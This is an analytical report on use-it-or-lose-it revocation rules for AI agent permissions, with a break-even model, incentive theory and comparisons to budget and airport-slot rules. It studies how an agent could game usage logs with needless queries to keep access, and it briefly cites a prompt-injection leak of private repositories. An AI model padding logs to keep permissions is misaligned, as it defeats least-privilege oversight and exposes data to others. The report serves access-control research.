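# Use-it-or-lose-it revocation rules and the incentives they create for AI agents

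## What use-it-or-lose-it revocation is and why access systems use it

A use-it-or-lose-it rule withdraws a permission when its recorded use over a set period is too low. A permission is the ability, granted by someone in charge of the system, to perform one kind of action, such as reading a database or sending payments. Administrators have long applied such rules to people's accounts, and cloud providers now recommend them for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own actions and carries them out through software tools.

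An agent in a company's finance department might have permission to read the payroll database, which it last needed 80 days ago for a quarterly report on staff costs. The company removes any permission that goes 90 days without use, and the next report is due on day 92. If the agent does only its work, the permission lapses on day 90, and somebody has to ask for it back two days later. The agent could prevent this by running an unnecessary query on day 89. The query would return salary figures that nobody wanted, but the log would record a use and the 90-day count would restart.

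That query is a needless use, meaning a use of a permission that the current task does not require. It is also a retention use, because its purpose is to keep the permission. The details of the rule determine how tempting and how easy a retention use is.

### The parts of the rule

Use-it-or-lose-it revocation depends on what the system logs as use, which doesn't always match the ordinary meaning of the word. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, records when each account last tried to access each service, even if the system refused the attempt. Its more detailed record of individual actions covers administrative operations, such as creating and deleting things, but not operations on the data itself, so it doesn't show when an account reads a stored file. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a program that only tests whether it has certain permissions counts as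 using every permission it tests. An agent that ran this check as a precaution before each job would keep renewing permissions it never otherwise used.

Android defines use more strictly. It resets an app's permissions after "a few months" without use. According to Google's *App hibernation*, use includes opening the app, tapping its widget or responding to its notifications. Scheduled jobs and alarms do not count, which rules out the easiest ways for an app to register use by itself. But a direct call from another app is treated as use, so a developer with two apps on the same phone could in principle use one to keep the other active.

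The idle window is the period without use after which a permission lapses. Ninety days is a common choice. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, uses it to define an inactive account in *What is an "inactive user account"* (2022). AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes an automatic analyser with a fixed 90-day window that compares the permissions people and programs hold with the logs of what they did. Google Cloud looks back at most 90 days and lets customers shorten the wait for some recommendations to 30 or 60 days, which may make them less accurate.

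When Google announced in 2021 that it would extend the reset to older phones, it did not say how long "a few months" was. A reporter asked whether Google was deliberately withholding the exact value so that people couldn't use it to game the system, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was, according to The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021). So at least one designer of such a rule took gaming seriously enough to plan for it. The secrecy is limited, though, because the same article explains how developers can read the exact setting, in milliseconds, on their own phones.

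These rules also set a threshold for how much use is enough, and in all these systems a single event meets it. AWS rechecks its findings every 24 hours and automatically closes a finding once the permission becomes active, regardless of how often the holder used it or for what purpose.

Warnings about unused access go to people. AWS (2024) describes security teams that automatically send these warnings to developers, and AWS now supplies a suggested narrower policy to go with them. Android notifies the phone's owner which apps are hibernating, according to the Android Open Source Project. But an app can check whether the rule applies to it and ask the owner for an exemption, which lets it keep its access without faking use.

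The systems differ most in what they do after a permission goes unused. Android resets the app's permissions automatically and, since Android 12, also stops its background jobs. The cloud tools don't remove permissions themselves. In Google Cloud, an administrator applies or dismisses each recommendation, and a machine learning model helps avoid recommending the removal of permissions that the holder hasn't used lately but will probably need. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends working through the automated findings weekly and holding formal reviews at a frequency that depends on how much damage the agent could do. Human reviewers are there to add information missing from the logs, such as whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work.

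The finance department's automatic cut-off is therefore harsher than what AWS recommends, because a reviewer who knew about the quarterly report would keep the payroll permission. Human review weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the log still determines which permissions the reviewer sees as unused, and a retention use keeps a permission off that list.

The last part is the re-grant, which restores a lapsed permission, with whatever delay, effort or risk of refusal that involves. Opening a hibernating Android app ends the hibernation but does not restore the app's permissions, so the user has to grant them again. In a company, someone with authority over the access policy has to restore the entry. That might take anywhere from a minute to two weeks of tickets, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to let a permission lapse.

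### The security case

The principle of least privilege, that an agent should hold only the permissions its task requires, is a strong reason to remove unused permissions. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the principle to whole accounts. Under a NIST security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, organisations disable accounts that stay inactive for a period they choose, so that attackers have fewer ways in.

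An agent that makes a mistake, or that an attacker takes over, can do whatever its permissions allow, including things it has never done before. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one project. A common type of access token instead gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. The paper also cites an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. Permissions that the summary did not need made this attack possible.

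Dormant access is also poorly monitored. The PCI Security Standards Council observes that attackers often target inactive accounts because a changed password can go unnoticed. Agents are easy to create and forget, and Microsoft warns that dormant ones can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Always-On Agents* about stored credentials, which can keep working after the user meant them to lapse.

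Developers can't grant an agent exactly the right permissions at the start because nobody knows what they are. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The agent may discover that it needs a file or a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. Agents are also valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad sets of tools at the start, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft describes how excess permissions usually build up. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team adds more write access than it intended, and nobody later removes the excess. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security vendor's analysis in which accounts used 1%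 of the permissions they held.

Asking a person to approve each action, the obvious remedy, works poorly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure showing that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests.

Past use looks very attractive by comparison. The logs already exist, so collecting the evidence takes almost no extra work, and they show what the agent did rather than what a developer guessed it might do. A wrongful removal can also usually be fixed with one re-grant, while a dangerous permission left in place can lead to the loss of a company's payroll data. Fixed expiry, which ends a permission at a set time whether or not anyone used it, needs no usage records but also cuts off permissions in daily use.

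### When use stops being evidence

The argument for revoking unused permissions assumes that use is a sign of need. If the holder has a reason to use a permission even when no task requires it, the usage log no longer reliably measures need.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly usage logs can become poor evidence of need. Suppose a company's agents hold 200 permissions and need 100 of them. Over 90 days, they use 90 of the needed permissions and, by accident, 5 of the others. About 95% of the permissions they use are needed. The rule revokes the 105 unused permissions, including 10 that are needed. Now suppose the agents use most permissions that are about to lapse, and so keep all 100 they need and 80 they don't. Only 56% of the 180 permissions in the log are needed, which is close to the 50% share among all 200. The rule no longer revokes the 10 needed permissions, but it leaves 80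 unneeded ones in place instead of 5.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. AI researchers use the matching term "specification gaming" for satisfying the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. The day-89 query is an example because it meets the condition "used within 90 days" but defeats the reason for having it.

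An earlier access control scheme charged human users for permissions out of a budget that expired each round. Parkinson and colleagues report that its designers asked whether people would spend whatever was left to avoid losing it, much as departments do at the end of a financial year. Parkinson and colleagues respond that an agent's budget can run on much shorter time windows, and that delegating the decisions to an agent removes this kind of tactical spending by people.

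That reply is only partly convincing, because the proposal itself includes a use-it-or-lose-it rule. An agent gets a small permanent set of permissions for free and rents any others against a budget. Permanent permissions that go unused over a review window come up for removal, and permissions the agent rents in a large enough share of its recent tasks come up for permanent inclusion. The owner decides in both cases, and the paper adds that recurrent use shows operational need, not that permanent access is safe. Still, recorded use could win an agent new permanent permissions as well as protect old ones. Whether this would be exploited depends on who or what has a motive to exploit it.

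### Three routes to needless use

Training could produce a habit of using every tool now and then, even if nobody intended it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If an agent lost permissions during training and did worse afterwards, this process could strengthen the habit even if the model had no representation of the rule. For a 90-day window, the training tasks would have to simulate months passing. A reward that happens to favour calling tools, whether or not the task needs them, seems a more likely cause.

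A deployed agent could also work it out. Access is a typical instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. To plan the day-89 query, the finance agent would have to know about the rule, know how long the permission had been idle, expect to need it again, and remember all this between sessions. An agent that starts every task with a blank memory cannot do that unless something in the task reminds it. The agents that Ding and colleagues survey could do it more easily because they keep records of tasks, commitments and permissions across sessions. But the warnings go to people, so even these agents would have to learn of the rule another way, perhaps from documentation or their own instructions.

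The remaining possibility is that people make the agent use a permission just to keep it. An engineer who gets a notice about an unused permission, and remembers how long the last re-grant took, can schedule a weekly query or add a line to the agent's instructions. This possibility requires the fewest assumptions about AI, because the model needs no goals or unusual training to follow instructions.

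An access log that records only the agent, the database and the time may look identical in every case. Microsoft advises companies to also record on whose behalf an agent acted and which chain of steps each action belonged to. This would help reveal a query that served no task, but it wouldn't explain why the agent made it.

Searches of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that put AI agents under a use-it-or-lose-it rule and counted their needless uses of permissions, though the searches could have missed a test published only on a company website. In the closest proposal, Parkinson and colleagues would show agents a running cost for the permissions they hold and see whether the agents then choose less powerful tools. They have not run this experiment, and it would test pressure to give permissions up rather than pressure to keep them.

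A direct test of whether agents use permissions just to keep them would give the same agents the same tasks with and without an idle window and compare the results. Agents already use more power than they need even without an idle window. In a benchmark of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time even though a weaker one would have done the job. Needless uses counted only with an idle window would therefore be weak evidence that agents were trying to keep their permissions.

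## When a needless use pays: the calculation an agent faces

Even an agent that understood a use-it-or-lose-it rule, and cared only about getting its own work done efficiently, would let some permissions lapse. A retention use takes resources, and the permission it saves may never be needed. A small model makes this trade-off exact. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

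### The break-even cost

Suppose a permission lapses after W days without use. Each day, a real need for it arises with probability p, independent of earlier days. If the permission is still active, the agent meets the need with no added burden and the idle count restarts. If it has lapsed, the agent must first get it granted again, and L is the combined burden of the delay, effort and risk of refusal. The new grant also restarts the count.

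A retention use has a cost c to the agent and extends its access for another W days. The agent may care less about later costs than immediate ones, so it multiplies a cost k days away by gᵏ. At g = 1, it cares about a cost next month as much as one today, while at g = 0.5, each day of delay halves the cost's weight.

The agent should put off the decision until the last possible day, because a real need might turn up first and renew the permission for free. On that day it can pay c to renew, or pay nothing and let the permission lapse. What it gains by renewing depends on when the next real need arises:

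- If the need arises within W days, an agent that renewed meets it for free, and an agent that didn't renew pays L. Both then hold a live permission with a fresh count.
- If the need arises later than that, the renewed permission has lapsed too. The agent pays L either way, and again ends up with a live permission and a fresh count.

So the two paths meet again at the next need, whenever it comes, and nothing that happens afterwards can favour one over the other. The agent only has to compare c with the chance of saving L once. The next need falls on day k with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and the saving is then worth L × gᵏ today. Adding this up from day 1 to day W gives the break-even cost:

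L × p × g × (1 − (g(1 − p))ᵂ) / (1 − g(1 − p))

A retention use is worthwhile when c is below this amount. When g = 1, the formula simplifies to L × (1 − (1 − p)ᵂ), the loss from a re-grant times the chance of needing the permission within the window.

An agent could plan several renewals in a row, but it only needs to check whether one is worthwhile. If W days pass without a need, the agent faces the same tradeoff with the same odds. A second renewal is therefore worth the same as the first, scaled down by the discount and by the chance of getting that far. Further renewals can make a gain or a loss bigger, but they can't change a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss.

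Suppose the idle window is 90 days, a trivial query takes the agent 1 minute, and a re-grant takes 20. The agent has a 1% chance of needing the permission on any given day. The chance that it needs the permission at least once in 90 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, so a query is worth running if it takes less than about 11.9 minutes (60% of 20, before rounding). This one takes 1 minute, so the agent should run it.

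| Case (W = 90) | L | p | g | Break-even cost | Does a use costing 1 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 11.9 | Yes |
| Easy re-grant | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Short-sighted agent | 20 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Rare need | 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.7 | Yes |

The loss from a re-grant matters most, because the break-even point rises in direct proportion to it. If a re-grant took two weeks and the agent counted all of that time as lost, a retention use would be worthwhile even if it took eight days. An agent that can do other work while it waits loses less. The length of the window matters less. A 30-day window lowers the break-even point to 5.2, because each use preserves access for less time, and the query stops being worthwhile only when the window is five days or shorter.

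The query also stays worthwhile unless the agent is very short-sighted. In the starting case, it stops being worthwhile when g falls below about 0.84, at which point the agent gives a loss one week away less than a third of its full weight. Whether training gives agents any concern for later sessions is a separate question.

An agent that needs a permission once every 1,000 days will find that more than nine in ten of its renewals turn out to be unnecessary, but renewing is still the right choice. Renewing remains worthwhile until the average gap between needs reaches nearly five years. An agent that follows this policy makes about 0.7 retention uses per real use when p = 0.01, but more than 10 when p = 0.001. This is worrying for a security team because it makes the usage log least reliable for rarely needed permissions, which are the ones the rule is supposed to find.

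The finance agent from the earlier example has an easier decision, because it knows on day 89 that it will need the payroll database on day 92. Its break-even point is L × g³. With a 20-minute re-grant, that is 20 minutes for a patient agent and 2.5 minutes for one with g = 0.5, so even the short-sighted agent should run the query.

The model can understate the rule's harm because it assumes that the agent gets its access back after a refusal. If a refusal is final, L has to include every later task that the agent can no longer do. However, an agent that doesn't know the rule or the idle count can't do the calculation. A good estimate of p matters less, because when a re-grant is 20 times as burdensome as a query, the estimate can be far off and the agent will still choose correctly.

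### What the agent's sum leaves out

The calculation so far includes only the downsides for the agent, but a retention use can also harm other people, and h denotes that harm. The payroll query copies salaries into the agent's working context and perhaps into a log, where someone else might read them. If the permission is for sending payments, the agent might have to move real money to keep it.

Each day the permission stays live also carries an expected loss, r, from the security risk that the rule was meant to remove.

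In the starting case, a retention use adds about 60 days on which the permission is live. The figure is below 90 because a real need would often have restored a lapsed permission sooner. Each added day saves the agent an expected p × L, or 0.2 minutes, and exposes everyone else to a loss of r.

Suppose r is 0.3 and h is 2, with everything still in minutes. The agent would break even if the query took 11.9 minutes of its time. The query takes only 1, so the agent gains 10.9 minutes. Everyone else loses about 18 minutes from the longer exposure and 2 from the query itself, which makes the overall result a net loss of about 9 minutes.

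If r is well below 0.2, the permission is worth keeping for everyone's sake, and it is wrong for the rule to remove it. A retention use is still a wasteful way to keep it, since incurring c and h only resets the counter. The idle window depends on neither r nor L, so it is the same whether or not the permission is worth keeping.

For the permissions an agent always renews, the rule is also worse than having no rule. They stay live every day, so the organisation carries the same risk and also spends resources on the needless uses. The rule then helps only with permissions that the agent doesn't think are worth a minute to renew.

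The result changes if the agent gives weight to other people's losses. With the same numbers, an agent that counted h and r in full would put the total loss from the query at about 21, which exceeds 11.9, so it would let the permission lapse. Whether a capable agent makes retention uses therefore depends on what its objective includes.

### From the query to the report

An organisation that lacks the numbers for the break-even model can still draw a causal influence diagram, which needs only a list of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node represents something the agent tries to maximise, and the other nodes represent further facts about the world. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses,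 and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

On day 89, the finance agent decides whether to run the unnecessary query. In a diagram of this choice, arrows run from the decision to the usage log, from the log to the payroll permission, and from the permission to the success of the quarterly report, which is a utility node. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to a second utility node, the cost of running the query. The report's due date also affects its success, but no arrow runs from the decision to the due date. If the agent can see how long the permission has been idle, an arrow runs from that idle time to the decision.

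An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something because doing so helps the agent reach its objective. To test for one on some node X, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent could choose how its action affects X while the action's other effects stayed the same. If that choice would matter, the incentive exists. In symbols, for every optimal policy there must be some alternative decision d such that, given what the agent knows,

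E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where E[U] is the agent's expected utility under the policy, and X_d is the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d.

The patient finance agent does best by running the query, which gives it a utility of −1. Now suppose that it runs the query, but the permission alone takes the value it would have had without the query. The agent then loses 1 for the query and 20 for the re-grant, so its utility is −21. Because the two utilities differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the permission.

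We can tell from the diagram, without the numbers, that such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The usage log and the permission lie on such a path, but the due date doesn't, because the agent can't move the deadline even though it might gain from an earlier one. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) added the requirement that the agent be able to influence X, because an older definition counted things the agent could not achieve. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately.

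The "only if" half of the theorem is more useful to a designer because it holds whatever the numbers are. An agent has no incentive to change X if its decision can't affect X or if X can't affect its utility. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to get. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer affects its reward. Fixed expiry does something similar for permissions. It doesn't depend on the log, so a logged query can't affect whether the agent keeps the permission.

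The "if" half is much weaker. It is proved by constructing one set of numbers and functions that fits the diagram and produces the incentive. Other sets that fit may not produce it. If re-grants were free and instant, the diagram could have the same arrows, but losing the permission would do the agent no harm, so it would have no reason to care about the loss.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive that it shouldn't act on. In the easy re-grant case from the table, the agent's best choice is to let the permission lapse, at an expected cost of 0.6. If the permission alone behaved as though the agent had run the query, that cost would be zero. Because the two costs differ, the agent has an incentive to control the permission under the definition. But running the query costs 1, which isn't counted in the test because only the permission is changed. The incentive therefore exists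 whenever losing the permission has any expected cost. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, but the break-even cost can be used for that comparison.

Their results also cover only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. They concern agents that choose optimally. A real agent might never notice the path, or it might make the same query for another reason, such as checking that the database still works, and renew the permission as a side effect.

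*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It says an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would make some other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow she would stop. To test a machine the same way, researchers can fix the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin.

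For permissions, the test would be to guarantee that the payroll permission will not lapse, tell the agent so, and see whether it still runs its day-89 query. If it stops, keeping the permission was probably part of its reason. If it carries on, the query may be a habit from training or serve another purpose. The agent has to be told because, on Ward and colleagues' account, intentions depend on what the agent believes. An agent that doesn't know about the idle window can't intend its queries to prevent a lapse, even if they do.

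The test can mislead, because telling an agent that its permission is safe could have side effects, such as making it suspect that it is being tested. Ward and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did so, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, so the refusal is weak evidence that it had first translated the text in order to teach the user. Changing the rule for only some agents, and describing both versions in equally neutral words, would reduce this problem.

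### Whether most goals favour keeping a permission

The arguments so far start from an agent with a known objective and a likely use for the permission. According to a more ambitious argument that requires neither, almost any goal is easier to reach with more options, so agents will tend to keep their options open whatever their goals are.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on where it is. To see the basic idea, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the better of two gets 2/3.

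The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards to states and doesn't require the rewards to be random. It considers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, then the first action is optimal in at least as many shuffles as the second, under some conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes. Keeping the payroll permission looks like such an action, since an agent with the permission can do everything it could do without it and can also read the database.

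Turner and colleagues' results agree with the break-even model about the effects of patience and easy re-grants. An agent that cares only about the next reward may have no tendency to prefer the action with more options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise shows that how power-seeking an action is depends on the discount rate. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across a range of goals. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two differs by at most the range of possible rewards times (1 − g). With rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. So a patient agent loses almost no power when a permission lapses if it can get the permission back immediately.

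Critics accept much of the mathematics but dispute what it predicts. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, when a revoked permission is easy to get back, running a needless query to keep it isn't worthwhile, even though the permission is valuable.

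Gallow still finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and nobody knows what the agent likes, today's prize has a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait. Waiting carries no penalty in that example. A permission with an idle window is like a version of the game that penalises every wait, so whether the agent waits depends on the size of the penalty.

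Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to shuffling the agent's goals. An agent acts on the goals it has, and that it would act differently under most rearrangements of them is little evidence of what it will do. He also shows that the count depends on how one draws the states. If one replaces the single state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, then by the same theorem most rearrangements favour entering the network. Splitting "lapsed" into dozens of trivially different states would skew the count for a lapsed permission in the same way. The objection seems right to me for predictions about a particular agent.

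Much of Thorstad's paper, however, concerns whether AI systems would seize enough power to cause a catastrophe. He notes that although money would help him with many goals, he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent needs much weaker motives to run a one-minute database query than to rob a bank, and it may not see anything wrong with running the query.

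Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that it often can't be used to rank an agent's options without knowing something about what the agent wants. A retention use seems to be a case of this. If it took no time or money, the agent would have more options after it. Because it does, the agent must choose between keeping the permission and using that time or money for something else, and neither set of options need contain the other. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and read access to a payroll database falls far short of that.

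*The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the option-keeping argument against Gallow, concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size is not enough to predict behaviour. For permissions, at least, an organisation can estimate the size. Its ticket records show how long re-grants take, and it can time a query. The frequency of real needs is harder to measure because the usage log, the obvious source, may already include retention uses.

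## Budgets, airport slots and water rights: what organisations do under the rule

Organisations have long lived under use-it-or-lose-it rules, so their behaviour is a useful check on the break-even calculation. US government agencies lose money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Airlines can lose takeoff times they don't use, and farmers in the western United States can lose water rights the same way. These cases are not direct evidence about AI agents, but they do show whether people in a similar position use things just to keep them, and how hard it is for an outsider to tell when they do.

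### The rush to spend before the year ends

The best data are on US government purchasing. Agencies must commit most of their discretionary money by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends, or return it to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week earlier in the year. Their data cover 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion, almost every federal contract from 2004 to 2009. If spending were even, each week would account for 1.9% of the total. The last week accounted for 8.7% and the last month for 16.5%, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

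A spike doesn't prove waste. An agency might sensibly hold money back for emergencies and then, once the year has passed quietly, spend it on something useful. Liebman and Mahoney build this caution into their model, which divides the year into two halves. In each half, spending x dollars is worth α × v(x) to the agency. The number α reflects how pressing the agency's needs turn out to be, and v rises more and more slowly as x grows, for instance because the agency funds its best projects first. The agency doesn't know the second half's α in advance, so on average it spends less than half of its budget in the first half. Then it spends everything that remains, because unspent money is worth nothing to it. Spending counts as wasteful when

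α × v′(x) < λ

where the left side is the value of the last dollar spent and λ is the cost to society of providing that dollar. If the second half brings no emergency, some of the reserve will go on purchases that meet this definition.

Liebman and Mahoney tested this on 686 major IT projects worth $130 billion. The government rates these projects with an index that combines the opinion of the agency's chief information officer with data on cost and delays. Projects that began in the last week of the year had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower rating. The American Economic Association reports that about 26% of them got one of the lowest scores, compared with 3% of projects from the rest of the year.

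Most of this drop came from the chief information officers' evaluations. In the appendix to the 2017 paper, Liebman and Mahoney show that the odds of a better evaluation from the agency's officer were about a seventh as high for last-week projects as for other projects, while cost and schedule scores were not clearly worse. This fits pointless projects better than botched ones, since an agency can buy a computer system it doesn't need and still receive it on time and within budget. But the result depends heavily on the opinions of the officers, who may have known which projects were last-minute purchases.

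Late budgets explain a little of the spike. Congress often passes the annual budget well into the fiscal year, which leaves agencies less time to spend it. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay, roughly the average in the 2000s, adds about one percentage point to the last week's share of spending. Most of that week's 8.7% share would remain if Congress passed budgets on time.

The Department of Justice is the closest thing to a test of the rule itself, because it has special authority to roll unused money into a fund for the next year's IT spending. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney found no year-end spike in Justice's IT spending. The spike was missing only where the authority applied, as Justice bought much less IT at the end of the year relative to both its own other purchases and other agencies' IT purchases. With a full set of controls, IT projects from the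 last week of the year scored about 1 point lower for quality on a ten-point scale at other agencies, but about 1.4 points higher at Justice. However, Justice ran only 15 of the 686 projects, and Liebman and Mahoney caution that the quality result rests on one agency and a small number of contracts.

Liebman and Mahoney also estimated the value of rollover by simulating agencies that could keep unspent money, using a model fitted to the observed spending spike and fall in quality. They conclude that, with rollover, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13% and still get spending of the same total value. The figure rises to 16% under a different formula for the diminishing value of extra spending. In the simulations, a grace period of one month gives 41% of the benefit of full rollover, and four months gives 90%. The rush doesn't simply move to the new deadline, because by then the agency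 has the next year's budget as a reserve and can use up the old money gradually.

### Expiring money and shrinking budgets

Agencies that underspend may also risk getting less money from Congress the next year. This resembles losing a permission much more closely than the expiry of unspent funds does.

Suppose a department has $1 million left on 29 September. If the only consequence of not spending the money is that it expires, the department has reason to buy furniture worth only $200,000 to it, because otherwise it gets nothing. It has no reason to buy furniture it would have to pay to store. If underspending also shrinks the next budget, even furniture that goes into storage might be worth buying.

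The finance agent's day-89 query is like the unwanted furniture. The agent runs a worthless query on the payroll database because of how a reviewer, or an automatic rule, will respond to a record of non-use. Access isn't a stock of money that the agent has to use up, so it would lose nothing on day 89 itself by leaving the database alone.

Economists call this kind of problem the ratchet effect. It arises when someone in charge can't observe what a person needs or can do, and so uses past results to set the terms for the next period. A factory manager who expects a higher target after a good year may hold production down, and an official who expects a smaller budget after spending less may spend more. Liebman and Mahoney, citing a 1985 paper by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, note that the ratchet effect could add to the year-end spending rush if Congress takes unspent money as a sign of reduced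 need, and that the effect is larger when Congress uses current spending as the baseline for the next budget.

Liebman and Mahoney's data don't show how much the fear of budget cuts adds to the spike, though. Expiry alone produces the spike in their model, so the spike isn't evidence that agencies also fear cuts. If anything, the Justice result suggests that such fears were weak there. As they point out, an agency would gain nothing from rollover if Congress cut its next budget by every dollar it carried forward. Justice did carry money forward instead of rushing to spend it, so it presumably didn't expect such cuts. Congress may have paid little attention to the fund, or Justice may have trusted Congress to leave the money alone.

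Direct evidence about motives is scarce. The Mercatus Center, which has reviewed the subject, describes fear of future cuts as the alleged reason for year-end spending and notes far more anecdotes than data. Liebman and Mahoney mention a 2006 congressional hearing at which agency representatives admitted to a "use-it-or-lose-it" mentality, but an official could use that phrase about either threat. Chicago Booth, in a summary of the research, warns that agencies would probably reject rollover unless Congress committed to preserving the rolled-over amounts in future budgets. This prediction is plausible because a department that rolls money over shows Congress how much it managed without.

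So the most careful study of use-it-or-lose-it spending provides its strongest evidence on an incentive that has no counterpart in AI permissions. Evidence on the incentive that more closely matches the AI case has to come from other sources.

### Airport slots and ghost flights

An airline that underuses an airport slot can lose the right to it, which is much more like revocation. A slot is permission to take off or land at a busy airport at a set time. Under the usual rule, an airline that operates at least 80% of a series of slots, such as every Tuesday at 8 a.m. through the summer, keeps the series for the next equivalent season. If it falls short, other airlines can get the slots. Slots can be very valuable. CNN, citing a briefing for the UK Parliament, put the price of an early morning pair at London's Heathrow at around $19 million.

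Kösters, Meier and Sieg (2023), in *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate*, call a flight made to save a slot a "slot-rescue flight". Such a flight pays if the discounted profit from holding the slot exceeds the loss on the flight, a condition much like the break-even condition for a retention use. They assume this condition holds and work out which flights an airline would add. In their model, one airline holds all M slots at an airport and must use at least a fraction θ of them, so it must operate at least θ × M flights. If it holds 100 slots and would earn the most by operating 70 flights, a 50% rule changes nothing, but an 80% rule adds 10 flights. The airline puts most of the extra flights on short routes, where flights are easier to coordinate, and uses smaller planes.

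These flights can do some good. An airline without competitors offers fewer flights than would be best for passengers, so in the model the first few extra flights help passengers and airports more than they hurt the airline. As the rule requires more flights, the overall effect can become negative. A needless payroll query has no comparable benefit to offset its drawbacks.

Researchers had some evidence of slot hoarding before the pandemic. Kösters and colleagues cite a 2012 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found more frequent flights, smaller aircraft and emptier planes at airports with slot controls. Each could be a sign that airlines were protecting their slots, though other features of busy airports might also explain them. Researchers can't make the same comparison in Europe because all the major airports there have slot controls.

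When the pandemic emptied planes in 2020, regulators relaxed the rule. Kösters and colleagues list the European Union's changes. UK ministers announced their changes in answers reproduced by Parallel Parliament and in debates recorded by Hansard (2021, 2022).

| Season | EU threshold | UK threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 80% | 80% |
| Summer 2020 | Suspended | Suspended |
| Winter 2020/21 | Suspended | Suspended |
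| Summer 2021 | 50% | Suspended |
| Winter 2021/22 | 50% | 50% |
| Summer 2022 | 64% | 70% |

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, complained that even the 50% threshold was too high. He said the company would have cancelled many more January flights because of weak demand, but would have to operate 18,000 "extra, unnecessary flights, just to secure our takeoff and landing rights" (DW, *Lufthansa cuts winter flights over low demand*). Newspapers and campaigners began to write about "ghost flights", with few or no passengers.

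A Lufthansa spokesperson then rejected the term "ghost flights". In DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'* (2022), she said the 18,000 flights were normal flights with weak demand, open to passenger bookings and cargo. Lufthansa had already cut 33,000 other flights that winter.

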